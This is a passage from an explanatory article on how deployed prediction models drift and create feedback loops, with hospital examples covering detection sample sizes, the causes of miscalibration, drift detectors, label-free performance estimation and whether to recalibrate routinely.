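Crimes that residents report do not depend on where patrols go. Ensign and colleagues found that including these reports weakens the runaway feedback loop but cannot remove it without the correction. However, residents of some neighbourhoods may be less willing to call the police, which would bias the reports in another way.

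### How much evidence comes from deployed systems

Most of the evidence for these loops is mathematical or simulated. The policing results come from the urn model and computer simulations, not from measurements in a city before and after it adopted the software. Liley and colleagues illustrate their theorem with simulated scores, and the intensive-care and radiotherapy cases are hypothetical. These studies show that the loops can occur and under what conditions, but not how common or large they are.

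There is better evidence for the first part of the loop, that predictions can influence outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite research on interest rates that follow from credit predictions, and on house prices that respond to estimates from the property website Zillow. To measure the whole loop, researchers would also have to show that the changed outcomes altered a later model, and separate that effect from other changes over time.

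Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected a shift caused by a model's own predictions (*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, 2024). They propose an experiment to find such shifts. For some incoming cases, the analyst replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, such as "yes" for low values of a feature and "no" for high ones, then swaps the "yes" and "no" after a fixed number of cases. If similar cases become more or less common depending on which prediction they received, the predictions are probably the cause, because an unrelated trend would not normally follow the swaps.

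The method reliably detected strong loops in synthetic data but could miss weak ones when the swaps came too quickly. It raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs without a loop. Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested it on three datasets with artificially added loops, so it has not yet detected one that arose in practice. A video site could try the method by recommending some videos at random, but a hospital could not assign arbitrary risk scores to patients whose treatment depends on them.

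## Detecting the failure after deployment and finding its cause

A hospital that monitors its model usually notices an error before it knows the cause. Suppose that 20% of patients with a score of 20% used to have a complication, but 30% do in the latest figures. Whether replacing the score with 30% would help depends on why the rate rose.

### How many cases it takes to see the change

The rise may be due to chance. For a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real change 80% of the time, the hospital needs about

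n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

cases, where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one.

| Change in the rate | Cases needed at this score |
|---|---|
| 20% to 22% | 3,200 |
| 20% to 25% | 530 |
| 20% to 30% | 137 |
| 20% to 40% | 36 |

If the hospital scores 200 patients a month and a tenth of them get a score near 20%, it needs about seven months to collect 137 cases. If the model predicts complications within 90 days, the last outcomes arrive three months later. A bank with two-year loans would have to wait two years after collecting its cases.

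Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If the hospital runs the test on a new batch of patients every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. To reduce that chance to 5%, it needs a stricter threshold and about 235 cases for each check.

Slow outcomes can even make the event rate appear to rise. Suppose a model predicts death in hospital, and 20 of 100 patients admitted in the same week will die there. A week later, 12 have died, 28 have gone home and 60 are still in hospital. The death rate among completed stays is 12/40, or 30%, although the risk is still 20%. The hospital can avoid this error by following all the patients for the same length of time before it calculates the rate.

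### Eight ways to get from 20% to 30%

If the rise is real, or at least appears in complete records, any of these changes could produce it:

- Two thirds of the patients with this score used to have a risk of 10%, and one third had a risk of 40%. The two shares swap.
- A new kind of patient, with a risk of 70%, now makes up a fifth of the group.
- The complication becomes more common throughout the hospital, rising from 10% to 16% of all patients. This multiplies the odds at every score by 1.71.
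- New diagnostic criteria add 100 of the 800 patients in every 1,000 who would previously have counted as healthy.
- Doctors stop testing everyone for the complication. They test 500 of 1,000 patients and find 150 cases, while the other 500 include 50 cases that nobody detects.
- A preventive treatment used to lower the risk from 30% to 20%, and the hospital stops giving it to patients with low scores.
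- A machine in one of the hospital's two laboratories starts to read too low. Half of the patients with a score of 20% now come from that laboratory, and their true risk is 40%.
- The risk doubles from 20% to 40% for patients with diabetes, who make up half of the group, and stays the same for the others.

| Cause | Visible sign | Data needed to confirm it | Does recalibration help? |
|---|---|---|---|
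| Different mix of familiar patients | Features change, but the rate within each kind of patient does not | Old and new outcomes for each kind | Yes, until the mix changes again |
| New kind of patient | More inputs far from the training data | Outcomes for the new patients | Only on average |
| More common outcome | Odds change by the same factor at every score | Outcomes across the range of scores | Yes |
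| New definition | The rate jumps on a known date, but the inputs do not change | The same patients labelled under both definitions | Only if the new outcome is the right one to predict |
| Different patients tested | The share of patients with a recorded outcome changes | Tests of randomly chosen patients | No |
| Treatment that depends on the score | Treatment rates change near a threshold | Treatment records and a random hold-out group | No |
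| Faulty measurement | One feature changes suddenly at one site | Repeat measurements on reliable equipment | No, the input needs repair |
| Changed risk for some patients | Rates change for some kinds of patient only | Enough outcomes to refit the model | Only on average |

The hospital can start with the checks that need no new outcomes. It can compare the date of the change with its records of new guidelines and equipment, count how many patients have a recorded outcome, and plot each feature by site. It can then check the complication rate at other scores. If the only change is that the complication has become more common, the rate should have risen to 8% among patients scored 5% and to 72% among those scored 60%. If the rate among patients scored 60% is still 60%, the hospital can reject that explanation.

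A fall in overall performance is much less informative. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, present the views of a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. They warn that accuracy, sensitivity and AUC can all fall when the inputs change, when the outcome becomes more or less common, or when the relationship between inputs and outcome changes. Several of these changes may happen at once.

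### A detector that updates after every outcome

Many hospitals that do update their models follow a fixed schedule. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes this practice as inefficient and sometimes detrimental. Its researchers built an alternative, which Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, present. The detector works in four steps:

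1. Keep a calibration curve, and adjust it slightly whenever a new outcome arrives.
2. Use the curve to track how far the model's scores are from the observed rates.
3. Keep recent results in a window that can grow or shrink, and raise an alarm when miscalibration increases within it.
4. Return a set of recent cases that the analyst could use to update the model.

The first step uses stochastic gradient descent, which moves the curve a little in the direction that would have made the latest outcome more probable. Take a simple curve that turns a score with log-odds t into a probability q with log-odds a + bt. If y is 1 for a complication and 0 otherwise, the update is

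a ← a + η(y − q)  and  b ← b + η(y − q)t

where η is the step size. Suppose the curve starts on the diagonal, with a = 0 and b = 1, and η is 0.01. A complication in a patient with a score of 20% raises the curve at that score to 20.4%. A patient without one lowers it to 19.9%. When 20% of patients have complications, these movements roughly cancel, and when 30% do, the curve climbs. A larger step would follow the change faster but would also react more to chance.

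An adaptive-window detector compares the older cases in its window with the newer ones. Suppose the window contains 700 patients with a score of 20%. Complications occurred in 80 of the first 400 (20%) and 90 of the last 300 (30%), a difference of about three standard errors. If that exceeds the detector's threshold, the detector drops the first 400 patients and leaves the last 300 as candidates for updating the classifier's probabilities. The threshold has to be strict because the detector compares many possible dividing points.

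Davis and colleagues found that their system accurately detected calibration drift in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, the windows it suggested consisted mostly of cases from after the drift began, but some older cases can remain. If 60 of the 300 patients came from before the change, the expected rate in the window would be 28%, and recalibration would correct most, but not all, of the error.

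The suggested window may also be too small for the repair the analyst has in mind. It contains 90 complications, fewer than the minimum Van Calster and colleagues recommend even for a calibration intercept and slope. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) introduces a test for choosing an updating method that accounts for sample size and guards against overfitting.

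### Estimating performance before the outcomes arrive

The detector cannot react until outcomes arrive. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, propose a way to estimate a model's performance in the meantime. Their method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), needs old cases with outcomes and new cases without them:

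1. Estimate the density ratio for each old case, as in ordinary reweighting.
2. Recalibrate the model's scores on the old cases, using these ratios as weights.
3. Apply the resulting map to the new cases' scores.
4. Use the recalibrated probabilities to estimate how many predictions are right.

Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 new patients. The recalibrated probabilities average 70% for the flagged patients and 5% for the other 900, so we expect 70 of the flagged patients and 45 of the rest to be ill. That leaves 855 unflagged patients we expect to be healthy. The estimated accuracy is (70 + 855)/1,000, or 92.5%, and the estimated sensitivity is 70/115, or 61%.

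Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data with 959 combinations of dataset and model. They divided the new data into groups of 2,000 cases and compared PAPE's estimate of the model's performance on each group with the performance they later measured. The table gives the average error of these estimates, in units of the measure's normal sampling variation. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that the model flags.

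| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that performance has not changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Recalibrate on old cases without weights | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Calculate performance on weighted old cases | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Random variation alone would produce an error of about 0.82 even if performance were stable, so PAPE came close to the best possible result. Its advantage over the simpler weighting method was consistent but small. Three of the four researchers worked at NannyML, which develops monitoring software.

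PAPE assumes covariate shift and cannot test that assumption. If the risk doubles for patients with diabetes but the mix of patients stays the same, every density ratio is 1. PAPE then estimates a complication rate of 20% for patients with a score of 20%, as in the old data. The hospital would see no sign of a problem even though the true rate was 30%. PAPE also has no valid weights for patients outside the support of the old data. Białek and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

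Estimating a classifier's error on unlabelled cases always requires an assumption about how the data have shifted, because the same cases can fit either covariate shift or label shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) explains that a method that consistently estimates the error under one must therefore give the wrong answer under the other.

The estimate becomes more useful once some outcomes are known. Suppose the hospital observes that the complication rate has risen from 20% to 30%. If weighting the old cases to match the new mix predicts 30%, the change in mix is enough to explain the rise. If it predicts 20%, the recorded mix explains none of the rise, and the hospital should look for another cause.

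### Changes in the inputs as an early warning

A simpler approach is to monitor the inputs and treat any large change as a warning. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes in hospital data correspond to changes in model performance. They used data from MIMIC-IV, a public database, on 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital, then tested them on every year.

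The team grouped the years once by how similar the patients' data were and once by how similarly the models performed. Both groupings separated the early years from the later ones, close to the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. In one comparison, the data changed after 2014 and the random forests' sensitivity changed after 2013. For the random forests, a test of whether the two groupings were related gave P values of 0.02 to 0.03 on every measure.

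That is weaker evidence than the P values suggest. The test treats the 12 years as independent, but neighbouring years tend to resemble each other. If two unrelated series each changed once, at a random point in the 12 years, the changes would be within a year of each other about 26% of the time. The dates were also uncertain by up to a year because the database disguises them to protect patients. (The team repeated the analysis with three-year periods and reached the same main conclusions.)

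The study was retrospective, so it does not establish that a monitor would have given a warning in time. It also did not measure calibration. The result shows that one large change in coding coincided with a change in performance, which fits the fall in AUC that Lee and colleagues found at the same switch.

Input monitoring is most useful when the input has gone wrong. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an AI system for breast screening that began to recall three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment. The update had altered the images the equipment produced, while the AI system had stayed the same. A monitor that compared images from before and after the update might have detected the change long before anyone knew which women had cancer.

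The hospital cannot determine from an input alarm how much performance has changed, or in which direction. The patient population may get older without any effect on calibration if the model handles age correctly. In the diabetes example, the risk changes while the inputs stay the same, so an input monitor would give no warning.

### When a new baseline is enough

Once the hospital has ruled out faulty data, it must choose between adjusting the scores and building a new model. If the odds of a complication have changed by the same factor for everyone, adding a constant to the log-odds corrects every score. If the risk has doubled only for patients with diabetes, the same adjustment would give all patients in the example a score of 30%, when the risk is 40% for those with diabetes and 20% for the rest. A refitted model could give each group the correct score.

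Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, call these level drift and structural drift. They studied 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around the Polish region of Silesia between 2010 and 2020, using a registry that kept the same definitions throughout. They divided the admissions into five consecutive periods of equal size, trained a model on the earlier periods and tested it on the next one.

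The AUC on unseen periods ranged from 0.752 to 0.795, and the calibration slope from 0.99 to 1.19. In the last period, however, the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die in intensive care, and 40.5% did. The calibration intercept was −0.204. With the slope held at 1, correcting for this multiplies the odds by 0.82, which lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 45%. The team concluded that the model's overall level of risk was no longer accurate, but the weights of its predictors still were.

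The evidence for level drift is good, but a slope near 1 cannot rule out structural drift. The slope is a single number for the whole model, and it stays the same if the risk falls to 20% for half of the patients with a score of 30% and rises to 40% for the other half. The team's tests suggest that something like this happened. After they adjusted for other patient characteristics, the relationship with death still varied over time for 15 of the 37 predictors.

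The cause of the lower death rate is also uncertain. The number of units that contributed patients fell from 29 in the first period to 15 in the last, so the mix of hospitals changed as well as the patients. The last period also includes 756 patients with an outcome code whose meaning nobody could confirm. The team counted them as survivors because other entries recorded that they had improved and left intensive care. That is probably right, but if about 200 of them had died, the gap between predicted and observed deaths would disappear.

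### Whether to recalibrate routinely

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, argue that hospitals should test a model continually on new patients and use the results to update it, rather than validate it once. The developers of EuroSCORE, a model of risk in heart surgery, produced a second version only after about 13 years. By the time anyone tests an old model, its errors may already have harmed patients.

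Even a new model can be out of date. If the complication rate rises steadily from 20% to 30% over five years, a model trained on all five years will predict about 25%, which is already 5 points too low when the hospital starts to use it. A dynamic model can reduce this lag by giving less weight to older patients, but it then has less data. If every new patient reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, the effective sample size is about 200, and an estimated rate of 20% is uncertain by about 6 points.

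Two studies suggest that frequent updates can work. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, frequent recalibration outperformed the other strategies and depended least on how much recent data the analyst used. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* tested automatic updates on COVID-19 patients in New York, where treatments and survival were changing quickly. After every 500 admissions, the system checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients and updated the model if miscalibration passed a threshold. The updated models always outperformed the originals. However, a 2,000-patient window reacts slowly to sudden changes. If the event rate jumps from 20% to 30%, the average rate in the window is only 22.5% after the next 500 patients.

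The faulty laboratory machine shows why *Against reflexive recalibration* opposes such corrections when nobody has looked for the cause. If the hospital replaces the score of 20% with 30%, the reliability diagram looks perfect again. But the new score is 10 points too high for patients from the working laboratory and 10 points too low for those from the faulty one. The alarm stops, so nobody has a reason to inspect the machine. If someone later repairs it, the hospital will still be changing scores of 20% to 30%, even though 20% is now correct.

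The same recalibration would also do harm if doctors had simply become more selective about whom they test, because the original score of 20% would still be right for the whole group. When treatment has lowered the observed rate, recalibration can lead the hospital to withdraw that treatment.

These objections apply to automatic correction, not to regular testing, and Jenkins and colleagues themselves include a system that monitors constantly but updates only when needed. They also acknowledge that continual updates may change a patient's estimated risk from one day to the next even if the patient's condition has not changed, and that comparisons between hospitals need a fixed standard.

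Automatic recalibration makes the most sense when risks change quickly, outcomes arrive soon, and the scores have little influence on treatment or testing. In other cases, someone should investigate the cause before changing the scores. If the current scores could harm patients in the meantime, the hospital can stop using them for the affected group, or apply a temporary correction if it knows the true risk has changed. It should store the original score alongside the corrected one so that it can reverse the correction.
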